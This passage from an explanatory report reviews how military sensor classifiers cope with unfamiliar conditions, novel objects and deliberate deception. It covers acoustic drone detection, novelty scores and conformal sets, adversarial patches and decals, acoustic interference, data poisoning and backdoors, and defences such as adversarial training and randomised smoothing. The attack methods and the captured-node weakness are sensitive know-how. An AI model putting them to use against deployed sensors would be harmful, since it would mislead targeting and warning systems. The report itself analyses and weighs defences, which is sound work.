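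The extra recordings alone do not explain the gains. The group also trained a supervised Swin network on labelled samples from the earlier recordings and fine-tuned only its last layer at the new site. This network scored 63.7% on the quiet day and 41.8% on the noisy one, worse than either version in the table.

These results come from one site and two days. *VibroFM*, an extended version of the study, repeats the quiet-day figures for these two designs, so it does not independently confirm them. Kimura and colleagues call the evidence "anecdotal". Still, a drop of at least 28 points in every case is hard to attribute to chance.

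The group has since developed newer methods, so the 2024 figures are best read as historical. *InfoMAE* (Kimura, Li and colleagues, 2025) pre-trains a separate network for each type of sensor, then aligns the networks using a small number of simultaneous recordings, which are scarce in practice. SPAR, which Chen and colleagues have revised for a conference in May 2027, hides three-quarters of the data during pre-training and has the network reconstruct the missing signals and sensor positions. It also gives each sensor a small set of adjustable parameters to account for its peculiarities.

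On a test with four vehicle types and a "background" class, SPAR scored 99.3%, against 93.6% for FOCAL and 99.1% for AudioMAE, a method designed for general audio. SPAR's pre-training had included unlabelled recordings from the test site, so this result suggests that classification is close to solved at a familiar site. When Chen and colleagues left that site and a similar one out of the pre-training, the average error in locating a vehicle rose from 4.2 to 5.1 metres. On a harder task at another site, naming several vehicles at once and placing each to within 4 metres, SPAR's score fell from 41.6% to 19.4% when they left that site out, though it remained well ahead of the other methods.

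Even in these tests, the final layer was trained on labelled recordings from the left-out site. An army can collect such recordings if it can drive known vehicles past its sensors before relying on them, but not if it drops the sensors behind enemy lines.

### Drones at the front

The published test closest to real combat is *Acoustic UAV Detection in Battlefield Scenarios*, by Vilhurin, Sydorskyi and Shevtsov (2026). Zvook, a Ukrainian acoustic-sensing company, supplied more than 300,000 nine-second clips from two devices, one mounted 10 to 40 metres up on communication towers and the other about a metre above the ground near the front. Only clips from the ground device contain the target class, small drones such as FPVs. The training clips came from field tests away from combat. The researchers tuned their models on winter clips and ran the final test on spring clips from combat zones,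 at locations absent from the earlier data. They also kept all clips from the same continuous recording in the same data split, which avoids the too-easy test described above.

A basic network trained on both devices' clips detected 84% of the small drones in winter and 35% in spring. Zvook's own classifier fell from 94% to 60%. The best system, which combined two networks, fell from 97% to 74%. When these systems reported a drone in spring, they were right between 82% and 93% of the time, so most of their errors were missed drones.

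The drones seem to have sounded much the same in both seasons. In the networks' internal representations, winter and spring drones were largely mixed together, while background noise from the ground microphones formed separate winter and spring groups. Consistent with this, mixing recorded background noise into the training clips raised detection in the spring test from 45% to 77%, although the share of reports that were correct fell from 87% to 74%. With about ten times as many drone clips, and more of everything else, the best system's detection rate rose only from 70% to 74%. More recordings from quiet test ranges probably add little of the noise that caused the misses.

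The false alarm rate is harder to establish. The published counts imply that the best system raised about 148 false alarms on some 52,200 clips without a small drone, or 0.3%. But all except 2,549 of those clips came from the tower device, which never recorded a small drone in this dataset, so a network that learned to tell the two devices apart could rule out small drones on the tower clips from the device alone. If all 148 false alarms came from the ground device, the rate on its clips would be 5.8%, close to the invented node's 5%. A node that classifies a new clip every nine seconds makes 9,600 decisions a day, so it would raise about 27 false alarms a day at 0.3% and nearly 560 at 5.8%.

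The test also does not give a detection range in metres, because the people who labelled the clips judged distance by ear. If the classifier fails to detect a drone that was too faint for them to hear, that presumably does not count as a miss.

### The cost of a small processor

The *VibroFM* networks ran on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a bank card, and classified each two-second sample in less than 0.2 seconds. The pre-trained Swin version took up 45 megabytes. A smaller network, TSMixer, took up 7.5 megabytes and ran more than twice as fast, but its accuracy on the quiet-day data was 83.8%, compared with 95.3% for Swin. TSMixer reached 97.2% with ordinary supervised training, so it could handle the task but gained less from pre-training.

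Cheaper processors may have only a few hundred kilobytes of memory. Engineers can fit a model into them by quantization, which stores each of its numbers with fewer bits, typically 8 instead of 32. Jelsma used it to shrink the Twente vehicle classifier from 527 to 141 kilobytes, and accuracy fell from 87% to 82%. That is 18 errors in every 100 samples instead of 13, or nearly 40% more. The loss of accuracy depends on the task. A second Twente model, which estimates the direction of a sound, shrank from 154 to 48 kilobytes with less than 1% more error. That model was already imprecise, with an average error of just under 20 degrees, which would put a vehicle 50 metres away about 17 metres to one side. A buyer needs test results for the compressed model because the node runs that version.

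SPAR avoids the problem by running on a central computer instead of on the node. It has 205 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and each node sends the computer about 17.5 kilobytes of compressed data for every two-second sample. Because every node must send about 70 kilobits a second continuously, SPAR lacks the advantages of edge inference in bandwidth and under jamming.

Larger models are not necessarily more accurate. In the spring drone test, Vilhurin and colleagues tried a public audio model with 5.8 billion parameters that had not been trained for the task. It detected 34% of the drones, and only 2% of its reports were correct. Their own best system had about 62 million parameters.

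### Snow, angles and cameras

Snow, rain and leaves can degrade a camera's images, as wind can degrade a microphone's recordings. In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025), van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research institute, tested CLIP models on photographs of 18 types of military vehicle. CLIP models learn from captioned images on the internet and can match a photograph to a vehicle's written name without any labelled examples of that vehicle. The researchers covered increasing amounts of each photograph with grey marks that imitated snow, rain or obstacles.

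Scattered marks reduced accuracy more than solid ones that hid the same area. With about 80% of the image covered, one model's accuracy fell by 22 points with vertical bars and by 60 points with rain. Rain breaks up every part of the vehicle, while the gaps between bars leave some parts whole.

They also tested how adapting a model to the task changes its accuracy. Without adaptation, one model labelled 55.6% of clear photographs correctly. Training only its last layer, on 16 photographs of each vehicle, raised this to 84.0% (the paper's abstract gives 88.0%). But with snow covering 30% of the image, the adapted model scored lower than the original, at 43.1% against 49.1%. Training the whole network raised accuracy on clear photographs to 93.3%, and the resulting model did about as well as the original or better at every level of snow.

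Van Woerden and colleagues conclude that even full training reduces robustness somewhat, but they measure robustness by dividing a model's average accuracy by its accuracy on clear photographs, so doing well on clear photographs lowers a model's score. Undoing the division gives an average accuracy across all levels of snow of about 30% for the original model, 30% for the one with a new last layer and 42% for the fully trained one. On these figures, full training is the better choice in snow too. However, the snow consisted of grey dots, and real snow also covers the ground and changes a vehicle's outline.

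In a 2021 talk, Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described an experimental image-recognition program that had worked well on data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at a slant. On data from a different sensor, looking almost straight down at several missiles, it was right perhaps 25% of the time. The original account is Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The 90% in that title was the program's confidence in its own answers, not a measured accuracy, so the case is mainly an example of very poor calibration. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so it is impossible to tell which change lowered the accuracy. Air Force Times later wrote that the low score came "in real conditions", but Simpson was describing a test.

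The other report concerns Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for finding targets in satellite and drone imagery. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, falling to 30% in snow. Maven's training images reportedly over-represented deserts, which would help explain the drop. The figures came without the number of images or a false alarm rate, so they are weaker evidence than the TNO or Zvook tests.

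No newer accuracy figure for Maven seems to be public, although the system is now more widely used. Lawfare notes reports that it supported American operations against Iran and in Venezuela in the first half of 2026. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes software that lets people check the labels its models produce. The 30% figure may therefore be a poor guide to Maven's performance today. Most of the information published since then concerns earlier difficulties. According to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, training one algorithm might take 10,000 labelled images, and in 2021–22 the programme cut more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine. The algorithms struggled there with snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. A model trained on intact tanks may have no example that resembles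 such a wreck, even though a soldier would still recognise it as a tank.

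## Can a sensor recognise that it has met something new?

A novel input is of a kind that was absent from the training data, such as a new type of drone. An ordinary classifier still gives it a label from its list, even though none of them is correct. The turretless tanks that Maven's algorithms had trouble with in Ukraine were not novel in this sense, because tanks were a class in the training data.

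Suppose an acoustic node has five classes: motorcycle, lorry, drone, helicopter and background noise. For each sound, its network calculates five raw scores, z_1 to z_5, and a function called softmax turns them into confidences:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_5))

The five confidences always add up to 1, even if the object is a small ground robot that belongs to none of the five classes. If the robot's raw scores were 4 for motorcycle, 1 for lorry and −4, −5 and −6 for the rest, the output would be "motorcycle, 0.95". A real motorcycle with raw scores of 10, 7, 2, 1 and 0 would give the same output, because softmax depends only on the differences between the scores.

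Sensors routinely encounter new kinds of input in war. Liu, Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics*, point out that changes in hardware or firmware keep producing new drone signals. Many commercial drones are also easy to modify, according to Gao, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition*. Both sides have a strong reason to make such changes, because a drone that the enemy's sensors don't recognise is more likely to get through. A new type of drone has usually flown before anyone records its signals.

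The remedy is for the classifier to abstain, giving no label when it is too uncertain. To do this, the node needs a novelty score, which tends to be higher for new kinds of input than for known ones, and a cut-off above which it abstains. Researchers call this task open-set recognition or out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. The abbreviation OOD is easy to confuse with ODD, which stands for operational design domain.

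### Four novelty scores

In the simplest method, the node abstains if the highest softmax score, the largest of p_1 to p_5, is below a cut-off. This catches inputs for which no class scores highly, but it misses the robot above, which the network classified with a confidence of 0.95.

The energy score keeps the information that softmax discards:

E = −log(exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_5))

The real motorcycle has an energy of about −10 and the robot about −4. Known inputs tend to have lower energy, so a cut-off of −7 would separate the two. In practice, the energies of known and new inputs overlap. *Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors for Open-Set RF Fingerprinting* (Mondal and Sundaramoorthi, 2026) describes the energy score's advantage over softmax as an empirical finding.

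Another method looks one step earlier in the network, at the list of numbers from which the last layer calculates the raw scores. Call this list *f*. Engineers record the average list μ_k for each class and a matrix Σ_k that describes how the numbers vary together within the class. The Mahalanobis distance from a new input to class *k* is

d_k = √((f − μ_k)ᵀ Σ_k⁻¹ (f − μ_k))

For a single measurement, the Mahalanobis distance is the number of standard deviations between an input and the class average. For several measurements, a difference counts for less if the class normally varies in that direction. For example, a motorcycle's pitch rises and falls with the throttle, so an unusual pitch alone should not make it look new. Liu and colleagues set a separate cut-off for each class, at the average distance of its own samples plus three standard deviations. They treat an input as unknown if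 it lies beyond the cut-off of its nearest class.

The last method trains several networks on the same data from different random starting points and measures how far they disagree. A common measure, for *M* networks, is

D = H(average of p⁽¹⁾, …, p⁽ᴹ⁾) − average of H(p⁽¹⁾), …, H(p⁽ᴹ⁾)

where H(p) = −Σ p_k log p_k is the entropy, which is high when confidence is spread out. If one network gives 95% to drone and 5% to motorcycle and another gives the reverse, D is about 0.5. If both give 50% to each, D is zero, because they agree that the sound is ambiguous. The weakness is that networks with the same training data can make the same mistake, and then they agree on a wrong label.

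The methods differ greatly in the memory and computation they need on a small node. The softmax method needs no extra storage and almost no arithmetic, and the energy score adds five exponentials and a logarithm. For five classes and a list of 128 numbers, the Mahalanobis method takes only about 82,000 multiplications per sample, but its five matrices occupy about 330 kilobytes at 32 bits per number, more than twice the 141 kilobytes of the compressed Twente vehicle classifier. A single matrix shared by all classes would need about 66 kilobytes. An ensemble of five networks multiplies both memory and computing time by five, so it is the hardest to fit on a cheap processor or run from a battery.

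None of the four is reliably the best. *Open Horizons* (2025) compared the first three, and a nearest-neighbour score, on ordinary images. It reports AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen new input gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen known one, so guessing would give 50%. The choice of network mattered more than the choice of score. With ResNet-50, the Mahalanobis distance scored 48% and energy 65%, while with CLIP both scored about 88%.

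### Sets of labels with a guaranteed error rate

Unlike a novelty score, split conformal prediction comes with an error rate. It outputs a set of labels instead of a single label, and the set contains the true label with a probability that the user chooses in advance.

For example, engineers with a target of 5% errors might keep 99 labelled recordings out of training and use them as calibration examples, which set the cut-off. For each one, they calculate a score of 1 minus the confidence that the network gave to the true label, so a score near 0 means the network was confident and right. They sort the 99 scores and take the 95th smallest as the cut-off, because (99 + 1) × 0.95 = 95. If the cut-off is 0.90, a node in the field reports every label with a score of 0.90 or less, which is every label with a confidence of at least 0.10.

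In the first section, the classifier gave a drone confidences of 0.82 for drone, 0.13 for motorcycle and 0.05 for background. That drone gets the set {drone, motorcycle}, which includes the second possibility that a single label would have left out.

The guarantee assumes that the field recording comes from the same source as the 99. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order, so it has a 95% probability of falling among the first 95, in which case the set includes the true label. The guarantee holds even if the network is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, though a bad network produces large sets.

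The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that the 99 calibration recordings and the new one must be equally likely to have arrived in any order. Calibration clips taken from one afternoon's traffic don't meet this requirement, and neither do summer clips for a winter deployment. The 95% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With only 99 examples, the true figure for a particular node will usually lie between about 91% and 98%.

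The coverage guarantee is also an average over events. If one event in 1,000 is a drone, a node could leave "drone" out of every prediction set and still be right 99.9% of the time. Engineers can prevent this by calibrating each class separately, which here would take 99 drone recordings.

The guarantee does not hold for a truly new class, because the true label is not on the list and no set can contain it. If 10% of events are new and the rest match the calibration data, the sets contain the true label at most about 85.5% of the time instead of 95%. A new object also may not produce a large or empty set as a warning. At the same cut-off, for example, the ground robot would get the single-label set {motorcycle}.

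Engineers can apply the same ranking to a novelty score, flagging a recording as new if its score exceeds the 95th smallest of the 99. The chance of wrongly flagging a known input is then at most 5%, but there is no limit on how many new inputs go unflagged.

### Tests on radio, radar and sound

A useful test result therefore includes both the share of new inputs detected and the share of known inputs wrongly flagged at the same cut-off. Recent experiments on radio fingerprinting, which identifies individual transmitters by small imperfections in their hardware, provide both figures.

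Yao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Receiver Open-Set Radio Frequency Fingerprinting via Structure-Anchored Joint Adaptation*, trained networks on 37 Wi-Fi transmitters and tested them on the same 37 and 77 others. They compared their own new method with OpenMax, an established method that moves some confidence to an "unknown" class when an input lies far from the class centres. Mondal and Sundaramoorthi, at the defence company RTX, trained a network on three base stations in Salt Lake City and withheld a fourth to serve as the unfamiliar one. They tried three versions of the energy score that first adjust the network's internal numbers, for example by clipping unusually large ones.

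| Test | Known inputs wrongly flagged | New inputs detected |
|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues, OpenMax, original receiver | 10% | 74% |
| The same, different receiver | 10% | 24% |
| Yao and colleagues, own method, original receiver | 10% | 97% |
| The same, different receiver | 10% | 95% |
| Mondal and Sundaramoorthi, new station, first day | 5% | 71–87% |
| The same, second day | 5% | 31–43% |

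OpenMax became almost useless when the receiver changed, which matters for a network with receivers from several makers. Yao and colleagues' own method performed much better, but both methods had 20 labelled samples of each known transmitter from the second receiver. An army could collect such samples only for transmitters it can get hold of. The base-station results come from a single new transmitter and differ between its two recording days, which is a reason not to trust any one figure.

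Mondal and Sundaramoorthi also tested whether examples of the new transmitter help tune a detector. When they tuned the most flexible of their three versions on the new station's signals from the second day, it missed 99.5% of that station's signals from the first day. They then tuned it without examples of the new station, by removing two of the six known classes at a time and adjusting the detector to flag them (each station on each day counted as a class). This version missed 17%. A detector tuned on one captured drone may be similarly poor at spotting the next one.

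Radar results depend just as much on which objects are new. Lee and Kim (2024), in *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery*, used radar images of ten military vehicles. A network trained on five of them, a howitzer and four other armoured vehicles, gave clearly lower softmax scores to the other five, which included two tanks, a lorry and a bulldozer, than to the vehicles it was trained on. When they swapped the two groups, this difference largely disappeared. One version of their own method, trained on a quarter of the training images, detected 47% of the new vehicles with one grouping and 7% with the other, when 5% of known vehicles were wrongly flagged as new.

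Several seemingly better results are hard to compare with these. *JointHRRP-Net* (2026) accepted 99.75% of known aircraft in simulated radar data under jamming, with an AUROC of 90.53%. AUROC averages over all possible cut-offs, so it does not give the share of new aircraft detected at the cut-off that accepted 99.75% of known ones. *Deep Learning-Based SAR Target Recognition* (Yang and Zhao, 2025) reports rejecting 80.30% of unknown targets, but this figure depends on how many known targets the same cut-off rejects. Gao and colleagues report 96.08% accuracy in open-set tests with 25 drone types, which also does not correspond to a fixed rate of known drones being wrongly flagged as new.

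In *Improving acoustic drone detection generalization through pretraining and data augmentation*, Reuter, Ohlenbusch and Rollwage (2026) tried to make an acoustic detector recognise unfamiliar drones as drones instead of flagging them as new. They trained it first on general sounds, then on drone recordings with altered pitch, added noise and simulated microphone differences. The detector worked at up to 150 metres in one set of recordings, and the alterations helped most in the hardest unfamiliar conditions. When the class is as broad as "drone", a new drone model need not be a novel input. Such a detector is sufficient for a warning, but not for a node that must report the type of drone.

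A sensor can also make the opposite error and flag images as new when its classifier can still label them correctly. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025), Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues at US Navy and Air Force laboratories trained networks on simulated radar images of ten vehicles, with heavy random noise added. They set a nearest-neighbour cut-off to flag 1% of such images. On fresh noisy images, four networks flagged between 1.3% and 1.6%. Without the noise, they flagged between 48% and 92% of images, although they labelled between 91% and 99% of all the noise-free images correctly. The 1% limit no longer applied because the clean images were not exchangeable with the noisy ones.

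All four networks flagged every photograph of household objects and every image of pure noise. On real radar images the flags were somewhat informative, because each network labelled its unflagged images more accurately than its flagged ones. But Rainey and colleagues conclude that a flag is a poor substitute for measuring whether the classifier can do its task. They tested no new vehicle types, so the experiment shows the harm of abstaining too often but doesn't measure how well the method detects new vehicles.

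### Why no detector can work in every case

These uneven results have a theoretical explanation. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the team's 2022 conference paper, which proved that novelty detection is not learnable in general. To be learnable in this sense, novelty detection would need a single algorithm that trains only on known data and, given enough of it, gets as close as one likes to the best error rate available to its type of classifier. The algorithm would have to do this for every combination of known and new data that might occur.

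The clearest obstacle is that new objects can produce the same signals as known ones. If a new drone uses the same engine as a known motorcycle, some of its sounds may be identical to the motorcycle's. The best response to such a sound depends on how common the new drone is, which cannot be estimated from the training data.

The problem remains even without overlap, because a finite training set leaves gaps. A sound that falls in a gap could be a motorcycle in an unusual gear or a new drone. The training data is the same in both cases, so the algorithm produces the same rule, and the rule is wrong in one of them. Fang and colleagues proved that this makes the problem unlearnable for several common types of classifier. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, showed that it remains unlearnable even with no restriction on the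 type of classifier and when the amount of training data needed is allowed to vary from case to case.

Both papers also prove that detection is learnable under extra assumptions. Garov and Chaudhuri show that this holds if every new input lies more than some fixed distance from all known ones. The detector can then accept anything within that distance of a training sample and flag the rest, much as nearest-neighbour methods do. Detection is also learnable if known and new data do not overlap and one of them has a smooth distribution, so that neighbouring inputs are about equally likely. Fang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for images whose content and style differ clearly from the training data, which is consistent with Rainey's networks always flagging the household objects.

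The fixed distance is an assumption about equipment that the enemy has not built yet, and recordings of known vehicles cannot confirm it, however many there are. Testers can still withhold each known class from training in turn, or try captured equipment, and measure how often the node flags it as new. A supplier could then support a claim such as "detects unfamiliar propeller drones", but not "detects anything new".

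### What to do after abstaining

A node that abstains has still detected something and should report it. It can send "unknown object" with the time, the position if known, and the novelty score, or use a broader label such as "aircraft, type unknown". It should also keep the raw recording. The fusion node can then point a camera at the place or ask a person to listen. If the output feeds a weapon, that report alone should not be enough to treat the object as a target, but a warning service may treat it as a possible threat.

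The stored recordings can become training data for new classes. Liu and colleagues group rejected drone signals by similarity and propose each group as a new type. In their test on six withheld types, the method split one type into two groups, probably because its signal differed between hovering, recording and navigating. A person should therefore check the groups before anyone names them.

Abstention also adds a third option to the earlier rule for raising an alarm. If a second look costs C_look and settles the question in time, it is the cheapest choice when

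C_look / C_miss < *p* < 1 − C_look / C_false.

For the village siren, a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. If a look is a tenth as bad as a false alarm, looking first is best whenever *p* is between about 0.1% and 90%. This rule works only for familiar kinds of input, because the network that produces *p* has no class for a new kind of object. The node should therefore apply its novelty cut-off before using the rule.

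But C_look rises with the number of abstentions. Yao and colleagues set a strict cut-off to reject a fifth of known transmitters on the original receiver, and it let through only 0.75% of unknown ones. If an acoustic node also rejected a fifth of known targets, independently of its other errors, a 90% detection rate would fall to 72%, and the node would report the other 18% as "unknown".

In the earlier network of 14,000 nodes and 1.4 million events a day, wrongly flagging 5% of known sounds would produce about 70,000 "unknown" reports a day. If one event in 1,000 were new and the nodes detected two-thirds of these, about 1.3% of the reports would concern something new. Listening to every report, at ten seconds per clip, would take more than 190 hours a day. One analyst on duty around the clock could review 8,640 clips a day, so the network could flag no more than about 0.6% of its events.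 The radio tests above measured detection with 5% or 10% of known inputs wrongly flagged. The same detectors would miss more of the new transmitters if the cut-off were tightened to 0.6%.

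## How can an enemy mislead the classifiers, and which defences work?

An enemy can interfere with the target, the signal on its way to the sensor, or the training data and the model. The target is the easiest to reach, because the enemy usually owns it. Changing the signal takes equipment within range of the sensor, and tampering with data or models takes access to whoever supplies them. An adversarial input is one that someone has shaped to make a classifier give the wrong answer. Unlike an unintended novelty, such as a new type of engine, it may differ very little from recordings the classifier labels correctly.

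### Why a small change can have a large effect

During training, software adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss, a number that is high when the model gives the true label a low confidence. An attacker does the reverse, leaving the weights alone and adjusting the input to raise the loss. For an input *x* made up of *n* numbers and a small change δ,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + δ₁g₁ + δ₂g₂ + … + δₙgₙ

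where gᵢ is the slope of the loss for the *i*-th number. If no number may change by more than ε, the loss rises most when each one moves by ε in the direction in which its own slope points upwards. The rise is then about ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|).

Each term can be tiny, but a spectrogram may hold 10,000 numbers. The classifier gave the drone in the first section a confidence of 0.82 for "drone" and 0.13 for "motorcycle", so the raw score for "drone" was ahead by ln(0.82/0.13), or about 1.84. Suppose the lead changes by 0.01 for each unit of change in any one number. Shifting every number by 0.02 in whichever direction reduces the lead cuts it by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2, which puts "motorcycle" ahead. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out and typically change the lead by only 0.02, so a model can cope well with noise and still fail against a change designed to mislead it.

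Simpler classifiers can be harder to fool. *A Robust Approach for Securing Audio Classification Against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) reports that deep networks labelled everyday sounds more accurately, but support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, resisted attacks better. The paper suggests that support vector machines may be more resistant because they use a short list of features, which leaves fewer small shifts to add up.

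An attacker needs the model's weights to calculate the slopes, and an attack that uses them is called a white-box attack. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the weights, so they build a substitute model and rely on the change working on the real one too. Shipp, Clouse and colleagues (2020), in *Advancing the Research and Development of Assured Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, note that this matters especially to governments, whose models may not be public. But edge inference puts the weights on the node, and a node on a telephone pole is easy to steal. Unless its memory is well protected, one captured node could give an enemy white-box access to every node that runs the same model.

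### Decoys and printed patterns

An enemy can build a decoy without knowing the classifier's weights or calculating a pattern to fool it. An inflatable tank, or a cheap drone with the right engine, works because it has the features that the classifier learned. It may also fool other makers' models and human observers. It keeps working after a software update, whereas a pattern calculated for one model may lose its effect when the supplier retrains it. Decoys are therefore probably the cheaper deception in many cases, although this conclusion rests on arguments about access and upkeep rather than measured costs.

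Decoys also make true alarms harder to pick out. In a raid where one event in ten is a drone, 67% of the invented node's alarms are right. If the enemy sends one decoy with every drone, and the node reports both equally often, the figure falls to 40%, even though the classifier is working as designed.

Researchers have done far more work on patterns designed to fool a model. Matt Turek of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, described a sticker that makes a model mistake a tank for a school bus, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). Tests on overhead images show how much of that effect depends on laboratory conditions.

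Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, calculated patterns to hide cars from a detector whose weights they knew. When they pasted the patterns digitally onto car roofs, the detector's average precision, a score that reflects both missed cars and false detections, fell from 56% to 6%. A random pattern cut it to 20%, so covering the roof with almost anything accounts for most of the drop.

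The paper also reports results for printed patterns filmed from about 40 and 60 metres up. With a pattern on a car's roof, the detector's confidence was between 20% and 75% of normal. A reduction to 75% might not hide the car, since a confidence of 0.9 would fall to about 0.68, still above a cut-off of 0.5. Strips laid around the car worked best in digital tests but worse than roof patterns outdoors. The caption of the outdoor results credits an earlier study, so the measurements may not be new.

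A stricter test limited the attacker to what a real printer, vehicle and camera allow. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured which colours their printer could reproduce, kept the pattern to a flat panel two metres wide and removed detail too fine for a camera at altitude to resolve. They tested the pattern in simulation against a model whose weights they had. With the camera almost overhead, it succeeded 69% of the time at 19 to 30 metres and 4% at 50 to 63 metres. It never worked at viewing angles more than 60 degrees from the vertical. These figures come from only three vehicles.

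That model labels every pixel of an image. Against detectors, which draw boxes around objects, the pattern's success rate was at most 2.6 percentage points higher than that of a control of the same size. When Shrestha and colleagues printed the pattern and tested it outdoors, they found no evidence that the attack carried over from simulation to the real world. But the test could not rule out a success rate of up to 13.3%, and simulation had predicted 12.1%.

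Much of the loss in attack success comes from requiring one pattern to work everywhere. When Shrestha and colleagues made a separate printable pattern for each of 24 images, all 24 attacks succeeded. A single printable pattern for all vehicles succeeded on 42% of the same images. An enemy painting a lorry cannot choose how it will appear on camera, so pictures of single successes overstate the danger.

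The same study also shows that an attack may fail because it is weak rather than because the model is strong. One model looked almost immune, with an attack success rate of 0.5%, until the researchers found that their attack had not been working properly. The repaired version succeeded 5.9% of the time.

Earlier outdoor tests gave conflicting results. Shrestha and colleagues report that Du and colleagues found that patterns on and near cars carried over to the real world, while Hartnett and colleagues found the attack much harder than previous work had suggested. A test described as "physical" may also use scale models. The one in *CNCA* (2024), a study of vehicle camouflage, used two model cars at one-twelfth scale.

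### Interference on the way to the sensor

Jamming is the crudest form of interference. It needs power and proximity but no knowledge of the model. It can cause missed targets, but noise loud enough to drown out a drone is easy to notice. A signal shaped to mislead the classifier would be harder to notice but also harder to deliver. For example, to cancel a propeller's 200-hertz tone, a second sound must arrive half a cycle out of step with it. A timing error of 2.5 milliseconds, in which sound travels less than a metre, would make the tone louder instead.

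The older evidence comes from speech recognition. *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes altered recordings that fooled transcription software when supplied as files, but not when played through a loudspeaker. *Imperio* (2019) reports altered audio that still worked when played aloud in rooms with a broad range of acoustics. In both attacks, the attacker had complete control of the original recording, whereas an enemy trying to disguise a passing drone has to deal with its engine noise, the wind and the changing distance.

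The closest recent work is *On Adversarial Attacks In Acoustic Drone Localization* (2025), which studies drones that work out their own position from sound. An attacker with white-box access to the model can disrupt this calculation with a single loudspeaker outside the drone. The study also presents a defence that reconstructs the interfering sound from what the drone picked up. It used recordings of real drones and shows that sound can be a route of attack. However, it concerns finding a position, not labelling a target, so it does not measure the risk to a node like the invented one.

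### Poisoned data and supplied models

In data poisoning, an enemy adds or alters training recordings or labels so that the model learns something false. The enemy does not need to go near a sensor to do this. Poisoning may make the model less accurate, or it may also plant a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until an input contains a particular trigger. An ordinary acceptance test will miss a backdoor because the test recordings do not contain the trigger.

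Shipp and colleagues describe a slower attack, called the "boiling frog", on systems that keep learning from live data. The attacker gradually makes the data more unusual, so that no single change sets off an alert and the model comes to accept hostile activity as normal. Nodes that save unknown sounds for retraining, as the previous section recommended, are vulnerable because the enemy can supply some of those sounds.

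How often poisoning would succeed in practice is less clear. Shipp and colleagues cite research in which simple changes to the training procedure made earlier attacks fail, and in which some classes were much easier to attack than others. They recommend keeping track of where data and labels came from and who has handled them. For an army that buys a signature library with its sensors, this would mean asking the supplier for the history of each recording as well as for the finished model. (An enemy who takes over a node can skip the classifier altogether and send false reports, which is a problem for the fusion node.)

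### Adversarial training

The most direct defence is to attack the model during training and teach it the right answers. *Robust Processing and Learning* (2026) gives a general form for radar, lidar, ultrasound and camera data, which amounts to choosing the weights *w* that minimise

(1/n) Σᵢ max loss(f_w(xᵢ′), yᵢ), with xᵢ′ no further than ε from xᵢ.

For each training example xᵢ with true label yᵢ, the software looks for the altered version xᵢ′ that raises the loss most. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on that version, and repeats both steps many times. The training computer does the extra work, so the finished model runs just as fast on a node.

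*Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* (Gürel, Qi and colleagues, 2021) measured the benefits and drawbacks of this approach on pictures of road signs. The pixel attacks could change every pixel by up to 8 steps, presumably on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The sticker attacks imitated physical alterations to stop signs.

| Training of the network | Clean images | Pixel attack | Fog | Stickers on stop signs |
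|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.4% | 43.1% | 76.2% | 5% |
| Against pixel changes of up to 8 | 93.7% | 71.8% | 59.1% | 37.5% |
| Against pixel changes of up to 32 | 74.7% | 65.6% | 50.9% | 32.5% |
| Against patches covering part of the image | 97.4% | 28.8% | 74.0% | 90% |

Each defence worked best against the attack used to train it. Training against patches raised accuracy on stickers from 5% to 90% but made the network more vulnerable to pixel changes. Training against pixel changes lowered accuracy in fog by 17 points. That loss could outweigh the added protection for a sensor that operates in bad weather every week but rarely faces a skilled attacker.

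### Randomised smoothing

Adversarial training provides no guarantee, because a better attack than the one used in training may still succeed. Randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019, provides one. The software makes many copies of an input, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy, classifies them all and returns the most common label.

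Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and pB the probability of the runner-up. No change to the input shorter than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can alter the result. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The formula comes from asking how much a shift can matter when noise already blurs the input. A change of length *r* moves the centre of the noise by *r*. At worst, this lowers pA to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ) and raises pB to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ), and these become equal when *r* reaches R. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the inverses are 1.28 and −1.28, so R ≈ 0.64.

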